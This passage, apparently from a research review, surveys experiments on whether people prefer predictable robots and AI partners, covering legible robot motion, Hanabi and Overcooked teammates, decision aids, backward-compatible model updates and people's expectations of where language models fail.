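In a simulated version of the task, 20 people tried three levels of legibility. Halfway through, the program paused and people had to say which object the robot had inferred. They answered correctly 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, compared with 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with strong legibility. Strong legibility also felt more intuitive than moderate legibility (8.35 against 6.70), but the rating for collaboration stayed at about 7, and some participants found the robot too assertive. Once people could read the robot almost perfectly, making it feel clearer didn't make it a better partner, which is what we would expect if people value clarity for its uses. However, the assertiveness may have hidden some extra liking.

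### Passing a robot in a hallway

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor cares little where it is going and mainly needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide laboratory hallway and place stickers on boards at either end, while a robot came the other way. Each person did this with five different programs controlling the robot.

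One program made the robot's destination as clear as possible. The robot moved along a corridor, where the efficient path to one end already rules out the other, so its motion was both predictable and legible. Participants still gave this program the lowest score for competence, 4.62 on a nine-point scale, though this wasn't reliably lower than the 5.05 for a program that signalled nothing. They complained that the robot "ignored my location".

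The two most successful programs, which scored 5.75 and 5.66, signalled a passing side early and adapted it to the walker. Another program also signalled early but picked the side at random, and it scored 5.05.

Goyal and colleagues measured how long before their closest approach the walker and the robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance. This was 1.22 seconds with the random program and 1.16 with one of the adaptive programs, so walkers seem to have known where to go about equally early. Yet they rated the adaptive program as more competent and less uncomfortable. If they had rewarded only foresight, the two programs should have scored about the same, so they apparently also liked a robot that made way for them. The timing is an indirect measure of foresight, because it also depends on how the walker moves. When the researchers asked people whether they could quickly tell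 where the robot was heading, the answers didn't differ reliably between the five programs.

In a further study, 45 other people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive programs still settled the passing side earlier, 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the program that signalled nothing. But participants' ratings of the programs no longer differed reliably. It seems people can benefit from a legible robot without rewarding it with higher ratings. Distraction may not be the cause, though, because a direct comparison of the two studies found no evidence that it changed the effect of any program.

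In the hallway, people changed speed less abruptly beside the robots that signalled which side they would take than beside the one that didn't signal. They didn't have to give anything up for a clearer robot.

### Perceived safety and comfort

In the tea shop experiment, participants rated legible and predictable motion as equally safe, but most preferred the legible motion, so a feeling of safety can't explain that choice. The erratic functional motion scored lower on the scale for safety and comfort, but participants mainly complained that it was hard to coordinate with, and they kept working while the arm moved. Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting made participants trust the robot too much.

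*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023) studied 40 students who had never worked with a physical robot. Each student screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table, and rated their comfort after each of 12 rounds. The researchers varied the arm's speed, how far it entered the student's working area, and whether it moved straight to a block or took a legible path, meant to make its target clear. Only how far the arm entered the student's working area reliably affected comfort.

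The paths meant to be legible may not have been very legible, which would weaken this evidence against a link between legibility and comfort. The arm first lined up with the right column of the table and then moved along it, which Howell and colleagues believed would be easy to read. When the arm moved slowly, these paths made newcomers pause more often in the early rounds, possibly because the paths confused them. The robot was also slow even at its faster speed, so people had little to fear.

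The hallway results suggest that people feel safer when they can foresee whether a robot will get out of their way than when they can foresee only where it will end up. Participants thought the robot with the clear destination was more likely to bump into them than the robots that adapted which side they passed on.

### Getting used to a robot

With practice, people might learn to predict a robot that moves strangely, and then they would have less reason to favour one that moves naturally from the start. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested how much practice helps. They showed 25 online participants 13 videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in different places. Before and after the videos, the participants watched three possible reaches in each of several situations and picked the one they expected. They picked the robot's actual motion 62% of the time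 before the videos and 77% afterwards.

The researchers then repeated this with a less natural motion, in which the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Accuracy rose from 34% to 48%, and more than twice as many examples, up to 29, did not improve it further. When the more natural reach was among the options, people still chose it slightly more often than the one they had just studied.

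People can learn a robot's habits, but at least in one session, they learn them less well when the robot moves oddly than when it moves naturally. Training designed to teach these habits probably works better than casual exposure. People could still prefer natural motion after much practice because it remains easier to predict.

Dragan and Srinivasa also measured comfort by behaviour. They asked 16 people to stand as close to the physical robot as they could while still confident that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the videos, people stood 7.35 inches (about 19 cm) closer. Their answers to a question about comfort hardly changed, but those answers were already near the top of the scale before the videos.

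Although participants felt able to anticipate the robot, half of them ended up within reach of its moving arm. The researchers conclude that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it keeps people at a distance. However, the experiment had no group that spent the same time with the robot without learning its motion, so people may have come closer just because they had spent time around it.

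### Stricter supervision of a capable robot

In the experiments so far, the robots differed in how they moved but not in how well they did the job. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* varied both. An arm had to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and participants could grab and redirect it at any time. Without help, the competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of the 64 trials and the incompetent one in 25%. Each robot moved in a predictable, legible or deliberately misleading way, and each of the six combinations had 10 participants.

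The two robots differed greatly in skill, but their outcomes were equally predictable. The competent robot succeeded three times out of four, and the incompetent one failed just as often.

People corrected the competent robot in 9.8% of the trials in which it was about to succeed, but the incompetent robot in only 2.0% of such trials. The experimenters had expected people to trust the competent robot and leave it alone. People also let 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures pass, but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. The experimenters suggest that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, while they give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, even though the incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections, because people missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second.

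Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to step in, but with groups of 10, only a large effect would have been detectable. Correcting a robot needlessly is also different from rating it poorly or rejecting it. Still, if people interfere more readily when a capable robot seems to deviate, such a robot has more to gain from moving as they expect.

### Liking robots that make mistakes

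Some experiments suggest that people don't always favor predictable robots. In *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), 45 people talked with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and built things from Lego on its instructions. For 21 of them, the robot made eight errors. It interrupted the participant, fell silent for 15 seconds, repeated one sentence six times, and told the participant to throw three blocks on the floor. These 21 people liked the robot more than the others did (4.30 out of 5, against 3.93) and rated it as equally intelligent.

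Mirnig and colleagues had predicted that people would like a robot more if it made errors, based on the pratfall effect, a finding from psychology that a blunder can make an impressive person more attractive. Their evidence is weak because they compared three ratings, and even if the errors had no effect, there was roughly a one-in-eight chance that at least one rating would differ this much.

*To Err is Human(-like)* (Salem, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result. In the experiment, a humanoid robot spoke without gestures, with matching gestures, or with gestures that didn't fit its words. According to Mirnig and colleagues, people liked the robot more when it gestured, and most when the gestures didn't fit, even though they then did worse at the task. A companion paper by Salem, Eyssel and colleagues adds that people were also more interested in meeting a gesturing robot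 again, particularly if some of its gestures didn't fit. Mirnig and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment by Ragni and colleagues in which people competed against a robot at reasoning and memory. The participants enjoyed it more when the robot made errors, although they thought less of its ability and performed worse themselves.

In the experiments by Salem and by Ragni, people favoured the less orderly robot even though they performed worse with it. Any desire for predictability for its own sake was evidently too weak here to outweigh the appeal of a clumsy robot. But neither experiment varied predictability alone. Mismatched gestures also make a robot livelier, and an opponent that makes mistakes may be more fun to play against.

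The consequences of the error probably matter too. Mirnig and colleagues cite an online survey in which a service robot's mistake sharply lowered people's ratings of the robot and its service, and another in which people gave poor ratings to autonomous robots that failed. Getting the wrong order from a robot is a bigger problem for a customer than a robot getting stuck on a word is for someone building with Lego. The contrast between the studies fits the idea that people want predictability because it prevents trouble. It could also arise because people react differently to meeting a robot than to reading about one.

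### What small, short experiments can establish

With samples this small, the direction of a preference is more certain than its size. If 12 of 14 people prefer a robot, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%. For 12 of 18, the range is 41% to 87%. Results that show no difference are even weaker evidence. Howell and colleagues compared 20 people who saw legible motion with 20 who didn't. About half the time, a comparison of that size would miss a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is large enough to matter in practice.

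The way the experiments asked people for their preferences probably doesn't fully explain the results, because people also coordinated faster, completed more attempts or steered less with the robots they favoured. It could still inflate the preferences. A participant who tries several "programs" in a row and then has to name the best will look for a difference, and may settle on the difference that is easiest to describe.

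The results best fit the explanation that people want predictability as a proxy for coordination. In the tea shop, five-target and joystick experiments, people favoured the robot whose movements helped them do their part, and in the tea shop they did so without feeling any safer. But foresight was useful in all of these tasks, so people who also valued it for its own sake would have made the same choices. The follow-up to the tea experiment came close to separating the two explanations because it removed the need to coordinate, but participants reported only which motion they had expected. If they had also reported which one they liked, a continued preference for the legible motion would have counted against the coordination explanation, and a switch to the predictable one would have been a first hint that people like having their expectations met.

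The sessions were also short. Most lasted between 20 minutes and an hour, and the conversation and building with NAO took about 12 minutes. People may be charmed the first time a robot repeats a sentence six times but find it unbearable after a week, so their liking for faulty robots could fade. Their preference for clear motion could also fade as they learn a robot's habits, or grow as they tire of watching it closely.

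None of these experiments had participants pick a robot for another round in which their pay depended on the result. The experiments therefore show that some participants preferred the clearer robot, but not how many points or dollars they would have given up to keep it.

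## Experiments with AI partners in cooperative games

Cooperative games have a shared score, which most of the robot experiments lacked, so researchers can measure in points how much performance people give up for a predictable partner. Much of this research uses Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players build five piles, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. A discard earns a token back. A third wrongly played card ends the game, and a perfect game scores 25.

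It is hard to be a good partner in Hanabi without being fairly predictable, because hints are scarce and good players infer more from them than their literal meaning. If a partner points out a single 2 when the red pile needs one, the partner probably means "play this card". A player who can't tell why a partner gave a hint, or whether the partner will act on theirs, loses much of the information the game allows.

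### A preference without a difference in score

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two partners: SmartBot, a rule-based agent, and a learned agent trained with Other-Play, a method meant to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Both were among the strongest agents of their kind. In earlier work, the learned agent averaged 24.1 points when it played with a copy of itself, and SmartBot averaged 23.0. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it.

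Scores didn't differ significantly between SmartBot and the other AI partner, but participants favoured SmartBot in seven of the eight direct comparisons, including which agent they trusted, understood and preferred to play with. The eighth, on mental workload, had no clear winner. Participants didn't know which partner was which. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, states in its news account that all 29 people clearly preferred SmartBot, but the paper makes the weaker claim that there was a significant preference on average.

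On average, then, participants scored no lower with the rule-based partner they preferred. But Hanabi scores depend heavily on the shuffle, so with 29 people a modest difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Scores also rose from the first set of games to the second, which suggests people were still learning.

A few participants seem to have preferred SmartBot despite scoring better with the learned agent. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the learned agent, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot. However, selecting people who did very well with one agent exaggerates that agent's advantage, since lucky cards helped them qualify. The largest gap for any participant, 57 points, was in SmartBot's favour. The stated preferences also had no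 consequences, since nobody had to play another game with the partner they preferred. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the top scorer received another $50.

These cases do show that people can dislike a partner that has just brought them a high score.

### What went wrong with the learned partner

The study measured predictability by whether people found the learned agent "reliable". A partner can seem unreliable because it is surprising or because it plays badly, so the study doesn't show that people disliked the agent because they couldn't predict it, although later papers have drawn that conclusion. Participants' comments often mention bad play. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one complained. According to the Laboratory, another participant thought that SmartBot was dumb but workable, and that the learned agent knew the rules but didn't play like a member of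 a team.

In Hanabi, Other-Play is supposed to stop agents from inventing private codes, but some agents trained this way still use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card. The hint is efficient if the partner learned the same code, but it misleads a human player. The learned agent's skill depended on a partner who could understand its hints, so much of that skill was useless to the people in the experiment.

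Siu and colleagues compared 19 players who considered themselves experienced with 10 who didn't. Both groups rated SmartBot about the same. The novices rated the learned agent about as highly as SmartBot, but the experienced players rated the learned agent much lower.

The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations and can't do so with a partner whose moves make no sense to them. In support, they say that more experienced players tended to score higher with SmartBot but not with the learned agent. But the correlations between experience and score were 0.25 and 0.19, a difference too small to support that contrast. Experts may instead have been better at spotting bad moves. Under either explanation, the difference between experts and novices doesn't seem to come from a general taste for predictable partners, though novices may have had too few expectations for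 the agent to violate.

### Learned partners that people liked

The same group ran a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), with 241 people and eight agents. Participants' pay depended on their score. The researchers had the agents play with one another, calculated measures of their behaviour, and then checked which measures correlated with people's ratings.

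The follow-up didn't reproduce the clear preference from 2021 and describes the ratings of SmartBot and the Other-Play agent as "comparable". A group with fewer experts could have produced this result, since the novices in the first study also rated the two agents alike. The first study was so small that it may also have overestimated the gap. Either way, the best-known finding in this area is less certain than its frequent citation suggests.

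Some of the best-rated agents had been trained with off-belief learning, which builds up an agent's play in levels. At the first level, the agent acts almost entirely on the literal information in the game, so its hint that a card is red means only that the card is red. Higher levels add inferences about why a partner made a move. These ratings suggest that people don't object to training itself. They may object to private codes, which make a partner harder to predict and less useful.

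People's scores with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it. The correlation was 0.35, and it dropped to 0.20 when the researchers excluded an agent that picked legal moves at random. At 0.20, the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Plainly bad moves, such as throwing away a card that the team could have played, lowered ratings heavily. This may help explain why the score mattered so little, since a final score also depends on the shuffle and the person's own mistakes, whereas everyone can see who made a bad move.

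People also gave higher ratings to agents whose actions were more varied, with a correlation of 0.30 once the random agent was excluded. This counts against the idea that people simply like partners who keep doing the same thing, but it is compatible with a preference for predictability, because varied actions can still be predictable. An agent that hints when its partner needs information, plays when it has a safe card and otherwise discards will vary its actions a lot, yet an experienced partner can foresee most of them. An agent that discards on every turn would be easier to predict but much worse to play with.

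All these correlations rest on only eight agents, three of which were different levels of off-belief learning. Each measure of an agent's behaviour therefore has only eight values, however many people take part. Without the random agent, one unusual agent could create or hide a correlation of 0.30. The measures also correlated with one another, so people might have rated an agent with varied play highly because of some other quality.

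Another problem is that the teamwork score in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* combines answers to several questions, one of which asks about predictability. An agent that strikes people as predictable therefore gets a higher score by definition, so using the score to show that people reward predictability would partly correlate predictability with itself. Leaving out that question would remove this overlap, but a general liking for the agent could still influence all the other answers.

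A newer Hanabi experiment has a similar overlap. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The students then rated how cooperative each partner seemed, using a six-point scale that includes predictability and that the researchers were still validating. The person averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. The students found out whether each partner had been human only after the games, but before they filled in the questionnaire.

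The rule-based agent, whose developers had derived its rules from human play, came very close to a human partner. The learned agent had trained only with that rule-based agent. Attig and colleagues note that agents trained with a single partner typically make more mistakes and lose more games when paired with anyone else. They also expected this agent to be less predictable, so people may have rated it low for either its weaker play or its unpredictability.

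### When the better partner also seems more predictable

Many other experiments use a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about working in a kitchen. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. The team earns a point for each delivery. Players act at the same time and can get in each other's way, so they have to anticipate where their partner is going as well as what it will do next.

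In the first of two experiments in *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 59 people compare two AI partners in five kitchens. One partner had trained only with itself, while the other had experienced many styles of play because its incentives kept changing during training, sometimes rewarding it for delivering dishes and sometimes penalizing it. People delivered more dishes with the second partner in four of the five kitchens and preferred it in the same four, so they did not have to choose between a higher score and the partner they liked more.

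The same happened in a related game about making burritos. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, had 66 people play for two minutes with each of three AI partners trained by machine learning. Players could see only the area around their own character. The researchers had trained one partner to estimate where an unseen player was and what they would do next. People scored 476 points on average with this partner, compared with 370 and 356 with the other two, and 48 of the 66 ranked it first. They also rated it the most predictable, at 4.83 out of 7, compared with 3.11 and 3.33.

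The agent had learned to anticipate people, not to make its own actions predictable. It may have seemed predictable because it turned up where people needed it. But it also came first in the other five categories, from adaptability to overall teamwork, so people may have liked it and rated it highly on everything. As in the robot tea shop, people can find a partner predictable just because it is easy to work with.

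Yang and colleagues made learned partners both more skilled and more predictable, at least in people's own judgment. Their result shows that people do not always have to choose between the two.

### Giving a partner a narrow role

The second experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez comes closest in this section to showing a real sacrifice. The 116 participants received a bonus for every dish delivered, so a worse setup cost them money. They could adjust their AI partner with two settings, one for putting onions in the pot and one for plating and delivering dishes. Each setting could encourage the behaviour, discourage it or leave it neutral, which gave nine combinations.

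Each participant played in two of the five kitchens. In each kitchen, they had three rounds with a partner they could adjust, three with a partner whose settings they could see but not change, and three with a partner whose settings they couldn't see. They then chose one of the three for a final round. After adjusting for people's scores, the researchers found that most would choose the adjustable partner in every kitchen. People gave up nothing by choosing this partner, since they could set it however they thought best.

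McDonald and Gonzalez reasoned that a partner is easiest to predict when its settings give it one narrow role, for example when the person encourages it to handle onions and discourages it from delivering. If people chose such settings even though others scored higher, they might be accepting a lower score in exchange for a more predictable partner.

In three of the five kitchens, participants favoured a narrow role even though other settings scored as well or better on average. In a fourth, they split between a narrow role and encouraging both behaviours, neither of which was the best option. In the fifth, where the layout forces the AI to do all the cooking and delivering, the vast majority encouraged both. McDonald and Gonzalez see "some indication" that people put predictability ahead of results.

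Some of these choices may not have been sacrifices. If another setting scored only equally well, participants lost no points by choosing the narrow role. If another setting scored better, choosing the narrow role was a sacrifice only if participants knew that. They had three rounds with the adjustable partner and could learn about one more combination from the partner with fixed, visible settings. They could therefore see the results of at most four of the nine combinations in a given kitchen, and trying that many left only one round for each of the three they chose themselves. Participants who picked a worse setting without having tried the better one were making a reasonable guess rather than knowingly giving up points.

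Even well-informed participants could have had another reason to prefer an AI with a narrow role, which is that it divides the labour. If the AI sticks to onions, the person knows to handle plates and deliveries, and the two chefs are less likely to run for the same onion or block each other in a narrow passage. The person has less to keep track of, even if the final score is no higher. An average over everyone who played with a setting may also understate how well it works for those who chose it deliberately and planned around it.

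A division of labour is useful partly because it lets people foresee what their partner will do, so this explanation still includes predictability, but as a proxy for easy coordination. An experimenter could test this with a partner that does every job but displays its next move. People who want foresight should be happy with that partner, while people who want a job of their own should still prefer the one with the narrow role. The experimenter could also show the average score beside each setting to find out whether people knowingly accept fewer dishes.

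### Control without extra foresight

After every round, participants rated how predictable, effective and enjoyable their partner had been on a 21-step scale. These ratings are a better test of whether people enjoy foresight than the choice of settings is, because the analysis compares partners with the same settings and accounts for the score.

When people could see a partner's settings but not change them, they rated it 1.76 steps more predictable than a partner with hidden settings, but not reliably more enjoyable (0.18 steps) or more effective (0.39 steps). When they could also choose the settings, the partner seemed no more predictable, but they rated it another 0.83 steps more enjoyable and 0.94 steps more effective. Delivering one more dish raised enjoyment by less (0.63 steps).

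Making the partner seem more predictable thus added little or no enjoyment, while giving people control added enjoyment without making the partner seem more predictable. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong desire for predictability itself. A weaker desire remains possible, because seeing the settings tells a person only roughly what the partner will do, and the enjoyment estimate is compatible with a gain of around half a step.

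Participants also rated partners higher on all three questions when the partners seemed to keep to their settings. For enjoyment and effectiveness, the effect was stronger when participants had chosen the settings themselves. People may mind unexpected behaviour more when it also goes against their instructions. The same desire for control could help explain the narrow roles, because people can see that a partner is obeying when it stops delivering dishes, while a partner with every behaviour encouraged may look much as it did before.

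### Considerate partners and fair contributions

Confining the AI to one job also gives the person something useful to do. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) found that having a useful role can matter more to people than the score. In their game, a person and an AI agent each steer a marker around a circular field and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. A target disappears once either player catches it. The researchers analysed data from 287 people, who each played with two of five agents, first with few targets and then with many, or the reverse. After each pair of rounds, participants chose the agent they preferred.

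All five agents were rule-based and planned up to three catches ahead, but they differed in how much they took the person into account. Each percentage is how often people chose that agent when it was one of the two they had played with.

| Agent | How it picks targets | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Goes for the most points and ignores the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
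| Omit | Goes for the most points but leaves out targets the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but keeps to the half of the field where the person isn't | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but waits about as long as the person does before picking a new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the targets worth least | 67% | 44% |

People rejected the Ignorant agent by a wide margin, although their teams did well with it. With few targets on the field, its teams had the highest average score, just ahead of the Omit agent's teams. With many targets, the Omit agent's teams did slightly better, but not reliably so. People who chose Omit over Ignorant therefore gave up almost no team performance. The Bottom-Feeder's popularity with few targets may be a better example of people sacrificing performance, because they often chose it over an agent whose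 teams scored more. But everyone received a flat $5 and played no further rounds after choosing, so these were only stated preferences.

Mayer and colleagues then examined what predicted people's choices. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect. People tended to choose the agent whose score was closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that took targets they were already pursuing. The researchers interpret the effect of unequal scores as inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal results that economists have long studied in interactions between people. Since the points didn't affect pay, participants may have cared less about equal rewards than about having contributed something.

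This explains only part of the choice. Measures of what happened in the game predicted 62% of choices correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Participants' ratings of the agents predicted more than 80%, but participants gave those ratings just before choosing, and someone who has just rated one agent more fun to play with will usually choose it.

Perceived predictability doesn't explain why people disliked the Ignorant agent. Participants gave all five agents similar ratings for "I understood the bot's intentions", the only one of the eight questions on which the Ignorant agent didn't stand out. One person complained that a bot changed direction to chase the circles worth most, so they disliked it even though they understood its goal. When there were many targets, however, people were somewhat more likely to choose whichever agent they felt they understood better. The Divide agent,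 the favourite in that condition, was also easy to anticipate in one respect, because it stayed out of the person's half. The same rule can make an agent both considerate and predictable, and the experiment didn't vary the two separately.

The same explanation could apply to the Hanabi studies. A partner that throws away a card just after a hint ignores the person's contribution and also defies their expectations. If people mainly want a partner that takes them into account, they could prefer SmartBot without caring much about predictability.

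Mayer and colleagues had also adjusted all five agents for predictability before the main experiment. An agent switched plans only if the new plan's expected score was at least 20% higher than the current one's. In pilot studies, people had found agents with a lower threshold erratic and agents with a higher one too rigid. Because every agent in the main experiment had the same threshold, participants never had to choose between a steadier partner and one quicker to switch to a better plan.

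## Experiments with decision aids and supervised automation

A decision aid recommends an answer, and a person decides whether to accept it. That person mainly needs to predict whether the answer will be right, so outcome predictability matters more here than it did in the games. An aid that makes more mistakes can be the better choice if its user can predict when it will be wrong.

Suppose aid A is right in 92% of cases and nothing about a case reveals when it will be wrong. Aid B is right in only 88%, but the user recognises every case it gets wrong. Without help, the user gets 80% of cases right. With A, the user does best to accept every answer, so the team is right 92% of the time. With B, the user accepts the correct answers and solves most of the remaining cases alone:

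0.88 + 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.976

B is less competent than A, but the team does better with it, so a user who prefers B gives up nothing.

B is still the better aid if the user recognises more than about 42% of its errors and never overrides a correct answer. Needless overrides reduce accuracy because the user's own answer is wrong one time in five. A user who recognises 60% of B's errors can override up to 10% of its correct answers before A becomes the better aid. If the user recognises only 50% of B's errors, that limit falls below 5%.

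Foresight also becomes less useful as aids improve. If A were right 98% of the time, B's team could not catch up even if the user recognised every error.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) makes a similar point by comparing an AI system to a bridge. The pylons are what the system knows, and its answers become riskier in the longer gaps between them. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres should refuse to cross blind, although the plain average looks safe. If they could see the pylons, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones, just as a user might give an AI system only the tasks it handles well.

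Doubling the number of pylons lowers the experienced average to 3.4 metres, and then even the blind user should cross. In Gans's model, knowing where a system is reliable helps most when the system isn't yet good enough to use everywhere. Learning where it is reliable can take a long time if tasks differ in many ways.

### Updates that hurt the team

Users usually learn from experience where an aid makes mistakes, and an update can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will have to return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make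 the wrong decision for some of them.

To test the idea, the researchers paid online workers to play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as getting every blue square wrong, which players could learn from the feedback after each object. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but couldn't get better at judging the objects themselves.

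Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and an update about halfway through the 150 objects raised this to 85%. For one group of players, the rule behind the errors stayed the same. For a second, Marvin now made errors on only some of the objects it had previously got wrong, such as small blue squares. For a third, it began to make errors on objects it had previously got right.

The third group did worse than players whose Marvin received no update, even though its own Marvin had become more accurate. Updates that introduced no new errors improved the results. The second and third groups both had to learn a rule with three features instead of two, so the rule's complexity doesn't explain the difference between them.

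The payments made this outcome likely. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and at most 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents. With smaller penalties or a longer game, players might have earned more with the more accurate Marvin, since their results stabilised again once they had adjusted to it.

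The experiment shows why people might reasonably resist an update, but it doesn't show whether they do, because nobody chose between the old Marvin and the new one. The effort of relearning may be one reason some chatbot users object when a company replaces a familiar model.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They tested ordinary retraining by training one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times. They used data on whether convicts reoffended, borrowers defaulted and hospital patients died. In the table, quality is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

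| Prediction | Model | Quality with 200 examples | Quality with 5,000 | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Failure to repay | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
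| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The second model was always better overall than the first, but it got many cases wrong that the first had got right. In the worst combination, it got 60% of the first model's correct cases wrong. A model trained on 200 examples is crude and gets some cases right by luck, so an update to a mature product would probably introduce fewer new errors.

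Software with a high compatibility score can still have a serious problem, because the score depends only on how many new errors the software makes and ignores which cases they affect. The doctor's new software is wrong in only 2% of all cases, so its compatibility can't be lower than about 0.98. But it is dangerous if those errors affect the patients whose predictions the doctor has stopped checking.

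Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

With λ set to 1, an error on one of those cases counts double. The researchers tried many values of λ. Compatibility at first improved with little loss of quality, so a developer can give users some stability, but avoiding nearly all new errors could reduce quality a lot. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence less reliable.

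### Expecting AI to fail where people would

Players could see the features that determined Marvin's errors, but users of a general-purpose language model have to guess its weak spots from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, illustrate the danger with two imaginary models that both get all arithmetic right. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has seen it solve hard problems may trust it with all of mathematics, and would then get a larger share of wrong answers from it than from the first model, even though it can do everything the first can.

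In a survey, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks and trained a program to predict when people would change their minds. The program predicted that people would do so 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

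The researchers then used a program of this kind to estimate what people would expect from eight language models, and scored how well those expectations matched the models' results. For a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than failure, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored worst, at 0.466. For a user who requires 99% confidence, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly.

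The evidence for this reversal is weak. The gap is only 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated user decisions. At the strict setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would still have put its chance of answering those questions correctly at slightly above 60%, and they would have been almost as wrong about Alpaca's errors. The score is also scaled so that making fewer errors does not improve GPT-4's result. All eight models are now long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

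Other studies support the broader point that people are bad at predicting where AI will succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites one study in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance, and another in which predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

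In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer the explanation that people assume problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its errors were unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. Participants paid to predict its performance still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their confidence in it more than seeing it fail a hard one.

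In another experiment, these expectations reduced performance. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or the AI and saw the result before assigning the next. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With an equal mix, this policy solves 72% of the problems, compared with 66% when the AI gets all of them.

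At the end, participants chose a policy for 20 more problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% chose to use it for every problem and 55% chose the best policy. When the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% chose to use it for every problem and 73% chose the best policy. The more human appearance seems to have encouraged people to expect the AI to succeed and fail where a human would.

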